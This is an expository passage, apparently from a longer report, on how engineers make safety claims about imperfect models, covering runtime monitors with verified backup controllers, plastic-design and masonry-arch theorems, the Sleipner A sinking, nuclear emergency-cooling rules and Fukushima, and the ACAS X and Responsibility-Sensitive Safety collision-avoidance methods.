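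A simpler monitor would check only whether the level is below 100 litres, and would give no warning in this case. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain why checking only the limit itself is a serious mistake for physical machines. A program about to break a rule can often just stop, but a car that is supposed to stay at least a foot from other cars may already be certain to crash when it is still many feet away. The car's monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed, and that quantity comes from the safety proof.

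The conditions fall into two groups, which Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* calls controller monitors and model monitors. A controller monitor checks the chosen action, such as the flow, and can reject it before it takes effect. A model monitor checks what happened in the world, so it can only report afterward.

These formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns verified models and their monitors into machine code, with a proof that the code still does what the formulas require.

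### An advanced controller with a backup

ModelPlex fits into an older design called the *simplex architecture*, which has three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and may be too complicated to verify. A backup controller is simple, cautious and verified. A switching rule determines which controller is active.

In the cart example, the advanced controller is a neural network that chooses when to brake, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can, which slows the cart by at least 2.5 m/s². The software checks ten times a second whether to switch to the backup. At 10 m/s, the cart travels 1 m before the next check and then needs up to 20 m to stop. At this speed, the software therefore leaves the network in control while the wall is at least 21 m away, and otherwise switches to the backup. The cart stops before the wall whatever the network does, provided that the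 network cannot make it go faster.

Ammann points out that the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and check whether the backup could still bring the system to safety from there. It does not have to prove that the network drives well. This makes proofs much easier to find, and it suits AI systems whose inner workings nobody can verify. For physical systems, Ammann's thesis proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single unit. This is sensible because the switching rule and the backup both depend on the same figure of 2.5 m/s², so both would fail if it were wrong.

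Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs that don't exist in the real rubber, and by Ammann's account this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has certified how large the resulting error can be, but a monitor could compare each real bounce with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged. The example suggests that monitoring can make up for a missing error bound, though mainly where a failure does little harm, as in table tennis, where a wrong prediction loses the robot a point.

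### What a monitor can miss

A quantity that matters may have no sensor. The cart, for example, has to infer how well its wheels grip the floor from how quickly it slows. Mitsch and Platzer extend their method to such cases by including sensor errors and the imperfect effects of commands, such as wheel slip, in the model and the monitor. This works, but the check becomes slower or less precise. If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings may be off by 0.2 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, the measured deceleration may then be off by 2 m/s², too much for the monitor to distinguish good brakes from bad ones. Over a full second, the error shrinks to 0.2 m/s², but by then the cart has travelled almost 9 m.

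A tight monitor also gives false alarms. At ten checks a second, even one false alarm per 100,000 checks would stop the cart about every three hours.

The warning can also come too late. Suppose the backup controller takes over 21 m from the wall, but the floor is wet and the cart slows at only 2 m/s². Even a monitor that notices this at once can't help, because the cart is already braking as hard as it can. It hits the wall at 4 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback preserves safety if the monitor rejects a bad command before it takes effect. When the physics departs from the model, their result holds only if the fallback steps in as the departure begins and the world follows the model from then on. A real monitor doesn't detect the departure until the next measurement. The 2016 paper states that guarantees then require a limit on how far the real system can stray from the model.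 Without that limit, the monitor still detects departures when it takes measurements, but the fallback can only try to limit the harm. The limit has to come from evidence such as clean trials, so a monitored system still needs that evidence.

Some late warnings are avoidable. If the cart brakes briefly when the wall is still 60 m away, it detects the wet floor while it has room to stop. Ma and colleagues describe the same idea for a humanoid robot that carries a load over a floor of uncertain grip and tests the contact before it takes a step. They want such systems to be able to revise their plans, gather more information, or wait, as well as act or stop.

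A monitor cannot detect anything its model leaves out unless the omission affects something the monitor measures. If the model omits the person in front of the wall, for example, the cart's position and speed match the model until the cart hits that person. Ma and colleagues point out that better probabilities do not help with a hazard missing from the futures a model can represent, because recalibration cannot add it. People have to find such omissions during the audit.

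Finally, there may be no safe fallback. The cart can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and the humanoid may fall over if it freezes in mid-step. A car that keeps hesitating in traffic may block the junction or lead other drivers to behave less predictably. Ma and colleagues therefore want the software to confirm, before it approves an action, that a workable backup exists, that its observations are recent, and that the model applies to the present conditions. They report no experiments, and their proposal assumes that someone has built a backup. An AI system that gives advice has no backup once a person has read and believed a harmful message.

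### Whether a real guarantee would need a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but objects that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee. This objection is fair against anyone who presents a proof about a model as a guarantee about the world, but weaker against the conditional claim that Dalrymple and colleagues make, because the monitor gathers evidence about whether the condition holds. Mitsch and Platzer present their method in this way. They consider it very hard to validate a model for all future uses, so they only check whether it fits the current run.

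The monitor also lets people assume less. Without it, they must assume that the brakes never deliver less than 2.5 m/s². With it, and with occasional brake tests far from the wall, they need only assume that the brakes don't get much worse between a test and the next stop. This assumption is considerably weaker, and for brakes it is probably true. The combined system therefore has a better guarantee than the proof alone provides, although it is still conditional.

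In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that checks on a model have to continue for as long as the system is in use. Engineers validate a self-driving car for certain weather, roads and sensors, and the car then has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold and work out what follows when they don't. A model that has learned that accidents are more common in fog can predict more accidents on a foggy day. But deciding whether to slow down requires a causal estimate of how the car's own risk changes as visibility falls. Zou is working on "structural causal world models" that would represent causal relationships like this one, along with the assumptions behind a safety claim.

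Zou also notes that a car's perception software, planner, simulator, monitor and written safety case often come with separate models, which may set different limits for safe operation. The monitor may then confirm that visibility is above 50 m when the proof holds only for visibility above 80 m. ModelPlex avoids this for small systems by deriving the monitor from the same model as the proof. For a car that relies on learned perception, nobody yet has a single verified model from which to derive both.

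## Safe-side calculation in structures and nuclear plants

A bridge or a cathedral has no backup controller to take over if the engineer's model is wrong. Structural engineers therefore need calculations that err on the safe side, and for some structures a theorem provides them. Nuclear engineers have no such theorem, so they have relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

### A theorem that tolerates false forces

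Suppose a four-legged table carries 400 kg at its centre, and each leg can bear 120 kg. An engineer assumes that each leg carries 100 kg, which is almost certainly false. On a slightly uneven floor, one leg does not touch the ground, and the two legs beside it must carry 200 kg each to balance the load.

If the legs are made of a ductile material, which squashes a little without losing strength, the table still stands as the engineer predicted, even though the engineer was wrong about the forces. The two overloaded legs shorten while each still carries 120 kg, until the other two press on the floor and carry the remaining 160 kg.

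According to the *safe theorem* of plastic design, also called the lower-bound theorem, a structure will stand if an engineer can find at least one set of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the material's strength. The real forces may differ from that set.

The proof starts with a hypothetical collapse. As the structure moves, the loads do work W. The parts that give way resist with their full strength and absorb energy D, so the collapse can happen only if W is at least D. The engineer's forces balance the same loads, so they would absorb exactly W over the same movement. Because these forces are below full strength everywhere, W is less than D, and the collapse cannot happen.

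A sound over-approximation must include what actually happens, whereas the forces in the engineer's calculation need not resemble the real ones. This freedom is useful for old buildings, because the real forces depend on the order in which the masons worked and on tiny ground movements since.

The theorem has three premises, and the table can fail without any one of them.

- The material is ductile. Glass legs would snap at 120 kg, and the table would tip over before the other legs could help.
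- Movements are small. If the overloaded legs have to shorten a lot, the table leans and the load shifts, so the engineer's forces no longer balance it.
- Nothing buckles. A slender steel leg can bow sideways and lose strength as it bends, although steel is ductile.

### The masonry arch

Stone is brittle, so the theorem does not obviously apply to it. In 1966 the engineer Jacques Heyman argued that it does if three assumptions hold, which Bagi, in *When Heyman’s Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails*, lists as follows:

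1. Stone has no tensile strength, so it cannot resist being pulled apart.
2. Its compressive strength is infinite.
3. One stone never slides on another.

A joint between two stones can then open on one side and turn like a hinge while still carrying compression. This hinging takes the place of ductility. None of the assumptions is strictly true. The first seems to err on the safe side, since real stone resists some pulling, but the other two err on the unsafe side. Crushing is rarely a problem because most old masonry is under low stress. Sliding does occur, and *Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures* mentions a case at the head of a flying buttress.

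Under these assumptions, an arch is safe if its *line of thrust*, the path of the compressive force through the stones, can lie entirely within the masonry. Robert Hooke found in 1675 that this line has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, according to Ingenia's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*. A semicircle has a different shape, so a semicircular arch has to be thick enough for the line to fit inside.

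Let R be the arch's radius to the middle of its thickness t, and let w be its weight per metre. The line with the best chance of fitting starts at the outer face at the top and ends at the outer face at the ground. For the forces to balance, the horizontal thrust has to be

H = w[πR/2 − R²/(R + t/2)].

At an angle β from the top, the line then lies at a distance

r = [H(R + t/2) + wR²(1 − cos β)] / [H cos β + wRβ sin β]

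from the centre of the circle. The arch can stand if r never falls below R − t/2, the radius of the inner face. The critical point is about 54° from the top. For an arch with a radius of 5 m, the results are as follows.

| Thickness | Line of thrust at the critical point |
|---|---|
| 50 cm | 3.6 cm outside the stone |
| 54 cm | 0.3 cm inside |
| 60 cm | 6.1 cm inside |

The weight w cancels out, so only the proportions matter. According to *The effect of stereotomy on the shape of the thrust-line*, the engineer and astronomer Milutin Milankovitch published the first correct and complete solution more than a century ago, with a minimum t/R of 0.1075. The exact value depends slightly on the direction in which masons cut the joints. An arch at the minimum is on the verge of collapse, so engineers want arches considerably thicker than that.

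Bagi points out that engineers used the theorem successfully on a vast number of structures although Heyman had not proved it precisely. Como later proved it rigorously for a material that cannot resist tension anywhere. Meanwhile, many engineers had replaced Heyman's first assumption with the more accurate one that only the joints between the stones cannot resist tension, while the stones themselves can.

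Bagi shows that this correction can make the theorem fail. In one example, an arch of five blocks has stepped joints. A set of forces can balance the weight while only pressing on the joints, but it requires tension inside the middle block. The arch still collapses, as the middle block sinks and its neighbours swing aside. Heyman's original assumption would have ruled those forces out. In another example, a leaning tower of two blocks balances exactly on an edge, so a balancing set of forces exists, but the slightest push topples the tower.

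These small structures will obviously fall, but Bagi worries that a computer analysis might approve the same arrangement hidden in a large vault. The first example also shows a risk of de-idealization. The proof depended on the false assumption about stone, so engineers who replaced that assumption with a more accurate one needed a new proof.

### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its 110 m high concrete base consisted of 24 hollow cells with small triangular spaces, called tricells, where their walls met. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare it for its deck when a tricell wall broke. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that the base sank about 18 minutes later, after all 22 people on board had escaped unhurt. The total loss was about $700 million.

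The designers had used the finite element method, in which a computer divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) summarizes the investigation by Statoil, the field's operator. The model had 23,000 pieces, but where the wall failed, it calculated only 53% of the correct shear force, the force that makes one part of a wall slide past the next. The real shear force was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated one, more than a safety factor of 1.5 allows for.

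The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) compares the strength figures, expressed as the depth of water whose pressure the wall can resist.

| Quantity | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Actual failure | About 65 m |
| Greatest pressure expected in the operation | 70 m |
| Required strength with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
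| Strength predicted by the design code | 120 m |

A designer on land could have made the walls much thicker, but this structure had to float, so its margins were small. The designers even specified outer walls of 490 mm instead of 500 mm, which suggests they were very confident in the calculations.

A hand calculation would have given the correct shear force. Water presses evenly on the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. For a wall 5 m long, that is the pressure on 2.5 m of it. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, notes that this result is exact.

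The computer model gave no such assurance because standard finite elements are built to fit together without gaps as they deform. The stresses calculated inside them balance the loads only approximately, so they do not meet the main condition of the safe theorem. Smaller elements reduce the error, but an engineer may not know how large the remaining error is, or even whether the result is too high or too low. In NAFEMS's re-analysis, coarse models gave some shear forces the wrong sign. Even in the finest model, the answer varied by about 20% depending on which side of a cross-section the engineer took the stresses from. The same programs also calculate forces at the corners of the elements, which do balance the loads. These forces gave the correct shear even in the coarse model, so the method of reading the results mattered more than the amount of computation.

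More checks of the same kind did not catch the error either. The designers' software examined several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads and marked the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. It did not mark the ends of the tricell walls, because the calculated shear there was too low and the calculated strength too high, so the error also kept people from looking in the right place. Collins and colleagues add that expensive and very formal quality-assurance procedures missed it too.

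Correct forces would not have been enough. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint needed a detailed analysis of its own. The wall also had no stirrups (steel links through its thickness) where it failed. Concrete without stirrups tends to fail suddenly in shear, so the wall lacked the ductility that the safe theorem requires. Collins and colleagues calculated that with stirrups there, the wall could have resisted about 20 m more water, enough to survive the operation but not to provide the intended margin.

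The builder's own investigation reached the same main conclusion and confirmed it with tests on eight full-scale sections, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). For the replacement, engineers went back to the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier and added much more reinforcement. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it was standing.

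### Prescribed pessimism in reactor analysis

The forces on a wall have to balance, but no similarly simple check exists for a nuclear reactor that loses its cooling water through a broken pipe. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel, gets too hot and becomes brittle. The US regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness.

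In 1974 regulators also prescribed how to do the calculation. The current text, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, requires assumptions that mostly err in the direction of a hotter core:

- The reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power, unless the operator can show that its instruments justify a lower figure.
- Decay products give off 20% more heat than in a 1971 industry standard.
- The analysis includes the case in which the largest pipe breaks completely in an instant.
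- The most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling equipment.
- While water refills the core slowly, only steam cools the fuel.

The pessimistic assumption is not always obvious. Analysts have to treat the main pumps as jammed if that gives the highest temperature, and as running free otherwise. They also have to try at least three values for how easily water escapes through the break, and to extend the range if the worst case seems to lie beyond it.

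No theorem guarantees that a calculation built from such parts will overestimate the temperature. Appendix K had approved the Dougall–Rohsenow formula for heat transfer from the cladding to the surrounding steam and water, but later research found that the formula overstates this transfer under some conditions, which makes the fuel look cooler than it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless let operators keep using models it had already approved with the formula, because comparison with more realistic calculations showed that the models as a whole were still very pessimistic. The permission ends if other corrections lower a model's calculated temperature by 50 °F or more.

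### Realistic models with stated uncertainty

By the 1980s, research had shown that real temperatures in such an accident would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The NRC therefore gave operators the option of using a realistic model instead, if they compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits (Federal Register, 1988). The NRC accepts the 95th percentile, meaning a temperature that, according to the calculation, has a 95% probability of not being exceeded. It acknowledged that the calculations are too complex to determine this probability with full mathematical rigour.

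One common method uses the same arithmetic as a series of tests with no failures. Analysts draw the uncertain inputs at random and run the computer model 59 times. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so they can be 95% confident that the highest result is at or above it. This confidence accounts only for the uncertainties they put into the model, not for an unsuspected error in an equation, which would affect all 59 runs.

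The change had economic benefits and some safety benefits. The NRC expected some plants to raise their power by about 5%, which it valued at $18 million to $127 million per plant. Operators could also arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons strike the reactor vessel and weaken it. The NRC argued that needless pessimism can lead to worse designs and procedures, and that it uses up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere.

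But plants that raised their power would operate closer to the temperature limit and might release up to 5% more radioactive material in a meltdown. Operators might also install less emergency cooling equipment. The NRC considered the added risk negligible, mainly because a large pipe break is so unlikely. One commenter objected that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty, so it is appropriate to reduce them once research has reduced the uncertainty.

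This is reasonable for known uncertainties, but a large margin also covers errors that nobody has found yet. The Dougall–Rohsenow formula from the same rule, for example, did little harm because the rest of the calculation was so pessimistic. Researchers later found that cladding can also become brittle in ways the limits did not take into account, so the NRC proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. In July 2026 the regulations still contained the old limits.

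The 1988 rule also guards against errors that cancel. Operators have to report errors and changes in their models within 30 days if the absolute effects on the calculated temperature add up to more than 50 °F. For example, errors of +40 °F and −35 °F almost cancel, but they count as 75 °F. The NRC reasoned that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

### Fukushima and the choice of events

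All these calculations start from a list of accidents that the plant must withstand, its *design basis*. According to the Japanese government's June 2011 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the licence for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was based on a tsunami of at most 3.1 m. A reassessment in 2002 raised the figure to 5.7 m, and the operator, TEPCO, moved some pump equipment higher. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami reached 14 to 15 m.

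The main reactor buildings stood about 10 m above sea level, so the plant had some margin over the official figure. The water flooded emergency generators and switchboards, cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted. A rule like Appendix K's, which assumes the most damaging single failure, offers little protection against a wave that disables many pieces of equipment at once. A more accurate model of the cooling system would not have helped either, because the plant was far outside the conditions any such model covers.

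The government's investigation committee reported in December 2011 that TEPCO had calculated in a 2008 trial that a tsunami could reach up to 15.7 m at the site. TEPCO regarded the earthquake behind that figure as hypothetical and asked a panel of civil engineers to study the matter further. The plant's defences were still based on the lower figure when the tsunami came.

In July 2026 the American regulator, the NRC, proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* to define more explicitly which events belong to the design basis, using "determinate and data-backed thresholds". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that operators could also propose alternatives to fixed limits, and could change some calculation methods without prior approval if the NRC has approved their procedure for checking models. The agency hoped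 to give the commissioners a final rule around the end of the year. Explicit thresholds make the choice of events easier to criticise, but data are scarcest for the rarest events, and a threshold based on recent records could have excluded the 2011 tsunami.

### What each safeguard rests on

These cases combine three kinds of support, and each fails in its own way.

| Safeguard | Main support | What can defeat it |
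|---|---|---|
| A line of thrust that fits inside the arch | Theorem | Sliding, or balancing forces that need tension in the stone |
| A hand calculation of the shear in a wall | Law of balance | A load that the engineer left out |
| A safety factor of 1.5 | Margin | An error larger than the factor |
| 20% added to the decay heat | Margin | A larger error elsewhere in the calculation |
| The 95th percentile of a realistic model | Experiments and statistics | An error shared by every run |
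| A design height for tsunamis | Experience of past events | A larger event than people have recorded or accepted as possible |

A theorem gives the strongest support for a safe-side calculation because it establishes the direction of the error in every case that meets its premises, but those premises still need evidence. Engineers know mainly from experience that stones in old arches rarely slide or crush, and small-gain proofs in control engineering depend on measurements of the model's error.

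Experience is less reliable when it consists only of successes. The designers of Sleipner A used software developed for earlier platforms of the same type. Those platforms had not sunk, but that was weak evidence that a joint with a different shape and reinforcement would hold. Failures are usually more informative. After Sleipner A sank, engineers knew which joint to examine and which strength formula to distrust.

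Of the three, only margins can protect against an error nobody has thought of, provided it is small enough. They are also the easiest to remove, because a margin that has never been needed looks wasteful.

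## Collision avoidance in aircraft and cars

Too much caution in a collision warning system can cause accidents. Pilots who get many false alarms stop obeying them, and an aircraft that dives unnecessarily may come too close to a third aircraft. Designers therefore can't simply assume the worst. ACAS X, which advises pilots, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, both rely on very simple models of motion, simplified in different ways.

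### Advice computed in advance

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Its hand-written rules, which engineers refined over decades, mostly extend each aircraft's path in a straight line and assume that pilots obey. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they descended on a controller's instructions, while the second crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that reversing the advice to the second crew would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

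For ACAS X, the successor that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing, engineers write a model of how aircraft move, and a computer finds the best advice for every situation in it. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, start from a version whose state has only five variables:

- the height of the other aircraft relative to one's own
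- one's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the number of seconds until the two are closest horizontally
- the advice in force and the time until the pilot acts on it

In this model, pilots respond to the first advice after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4). They respond to changed advice after three seconds, accelerating at g/3. At all other times, the vertical speeds of both aircraft drift at random. The model leaves out turns, sensor errors, the ground and any third aircraft, and it assumes that the other crew never reacts.

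The designers put a price on each event. A near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, costs 1. Giving advice costs 0.01, as does reversing it, and each second without advice earns 0.0001. The computer then looks for the advice with the lowest expected cost by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment the cost is known. One second earlier, the cost of each piece of advice is its price plus the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

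J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_(k−1)(s′) ],

where J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds to go, C is the immediate price of advice a, and T is the probability that s′ comes next. The calculation covers 8.7 million states in under a minute and fills a table of 263 MB. In flight, the system only has to look up the answer once a second. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advice and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised a descent.

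Some of the results follow directly from the false assumptions. The table never gives a first warning in the last five seconds because no pilot in the model can respond in time, though a real pilot might respond in four seconds. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that pilots who don't respond in such a fixed pattern can make the system less safe, so later versions assign probabilities to many delays.

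Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tested the table in conditions it was not built for. They simulated a million encounters with a much more detailed model, based on nine months of radar data, in which aircraft also turn. When aircraft used TCAS, 1.13% of the encounters ended in a near collision, compared with 0.09% at best when they used the table, which gave about as many warnings. Robust planning against three different levels of random motion reduced this to 0.03%, with slightly more warnings.

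The omissions caused more trouble on approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. By 2012, a tuned version of ACAS X had nearly halved the risk of a near collision in simulations compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer warnings overall, but it gave over a third more warnings on these approaches. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed this increase to the model, which did not represent such approaches. It treated two aircraft, each keeping to its own approach, as if they might drift together at any moment.

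### Checking the table against a proof

The table minimises an average cost, so it comes with no proof that any particular advice is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues built a separate model to supply such proofs in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). Like the model used to compute the table, it is inaccurate, but in different ways.

| | Model used to compute the table | Model used for the proof |
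|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft | Changes its vertical speed at random | Flies in a straight line at constant speed |
| Pilot who receives advice | Responds with a set strength, after a fixed or random delay | Responds within a given delay, with at least a given strength |
| Time | One-second steps | Continuous |
| Aim | Lowest average cost | No near collision at all |

Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the gap closes at 800 ft/s. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or faster. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at g/4 or more, the aircraft reaches that rate within about three seconds. From then on, t seconds after the advice, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 ft, which exceeds 100 ft after 5.6 s. The advice is safe if the other aircraft is at least 5,000 ft away when it is given, because the gap is still more than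 500 ft when the height difference reaches 100 ft. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the distance has to be 9,000 ft.

Pilots who climb harder than this end up even further from the other aircraft, so the proof needs only a lower limit on their response, like the limit on the cart's brakes. The proof does not allow for similar variation in the other crew's response, so it no longer applies if they start to climb as well.

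Jeannin and colleagues turned this reasoning into general formulas for the safe region around each piece of advice and proved them correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The work took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such formulas automatically. A computer can use the formulas to check a piece of advice by simple arithmetic, without simulating the flight.

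They then checked all 648,591,384,375 states stored in version 13 of the ACAS X table. They counted a disagreement wherever the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. With a pilot delay of three seconds, they found about 15.2 billion disagreements, or 2.3% of the states. The other 97.7% include states in which no advice is provably safe. A longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports similar numbers for this kind of check but applies it only to the roughly 196 billion states in which no advice is yet in force. The disagreements make up almost 8% of those states.

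In one of these states, a pilot is climbing at 3,000 ft/min while another aircraft, 4,000 ft away horizontally and 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 ft/s. Without advice, the two would pass through the same height after 12 s, while still more than 1,800 ft apart, and would be well separated in height by the time they met horizontally. But the table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off about 155 ft higher, and the other aircraft would be within 67 ft of that height when the two met. The main cause was a poor estimate in the table of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began correcting.

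Neither model alone could have revealed this fault. The table's calculation relied on the timing estimates, so it could not expose an error in them, and the proof establishes which advice would be safe but not which advice pilots will get. Simulation can also find such faults, and the ACAS X team had independently discovered a similar case that way, but simulations cover only the encounters that someone generates.

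The comparison also exposed a fault in the proof's model, which assumed that pilots follow the first advice forever. ACAS X recomputes its advice every second and often waits so as not to alarm pilots needlessly. Jeannin and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement to accept advice if later advice can still prevent a near collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million disagreements, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, or at most 0.14% of the table. In one of them, climbing would have prevented a near collision, but the advice was to keep descending below an aircraft that was descending faster than ACAS X would ever tell a pilot to descend.

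Agreement between the models is weaker evidence where they share an assumption. The comparison assumes that the system has exact values for every position and speed, and that there is only one other aircraft, which neither turns nor reacts. It also covers only the states stored in the table, whereas the system in flight interpolates between them and then adjusts for the ground and for other equipped aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. One remedy they discussed with the developers was to check each piece of advice in flight and replace it if it falls outside the safe region, as ModelPlex would.

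The figures apply only to version 13, which the developers have since revised. ACAS X has grown into a family of systems. *ACAS X*, a page by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners, large and small drones, and helicopters, and mentions billions of hours of simulated flight. The airliner version has continued to change, and EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers one of the changes. The safe regions don't depend on the version of the table, so researchers can reuse them. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), for example, uses them to show how a safety proof can carry over when someone rewrites a verified model.

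### A safe distance between cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does without probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a mathematical model that people can read and check. Its best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

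Here v is the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is meanwhile still accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms are the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car ahead can stop. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

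Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then covers another 55.1 m while braking. The front car needs at least 25 m to stop. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving, which is roughly what driving instructors recommend.

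The table shows the effect of changing one assumption. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the required distance.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| The car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² at most | 25.4 m | 2,410 |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 45.4 m | 1,440 |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,030 |
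| The response takes 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| One's own brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² | 73.5 m | 920 |

Engineers can measure their own car's response time and brakes, but the limit on how hard the car ahead brakes is an assumption about a stranger's vehicle and driving. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a car following at 40.4 m hits it at about 6 m/s. If it runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the following car hits it at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h.

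RSS handles such cases partly by offering a weaker guarantee. Its rules define proper driving, but a car that obeys them can still be in a crash that someone else caused. For example, if another driver cuts in 15 m ahead, the car loses its safe distance through no fault of its own. It then has to restore that distance, with no guarantee that it can do so in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the rules would prevent all accidents if every car followed them, which will not happen while people drive. "Never cause a crash" is therefore a weaker specification than "never crash". It is reasonable for assigning blame, but passengers might expect more.

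*Algorithmic Ethics* also objects that the original proposal states its rules in equations of motion and ordinary language, without the formal logic needed to work out what they jointly imply. It proposes a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) fills this gap more directly for cars moving along a lane. It formalises the model in KeYmaera X, a later version of the prover used for ACAS X, and proves that cars that follow the model don't collide. It then turns the model into program code by steps that preserve the proof, and uses monitors derived from the model to measure how well a simulation agrees with it. When the simulation produces a counterexample, the method carries it back to the formal model so that people can correct the model.

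Proofs and simulations of this kind cannot establish what the sensors will detect. If the car overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s, it will keep a distance of 40.4 m when it needs 45.1 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites later work on uncertain perception and on fitting the model's parameters to recordings of human driving.

### Writing down what other people may do

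In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, that makes these assumptions about other road users explicit. It requires developers to consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". An overview written shortly before publication (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The overview also lists the quantities that need a limit in each of seven basic situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. When a car follows another, for example, its developers must assume a maximum for how hard the car in front can brake.

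The standard lists the quantities but does not set their values. German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². According to the overview, regulations contained hardly any other such figures at the time. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits on how other road users move.

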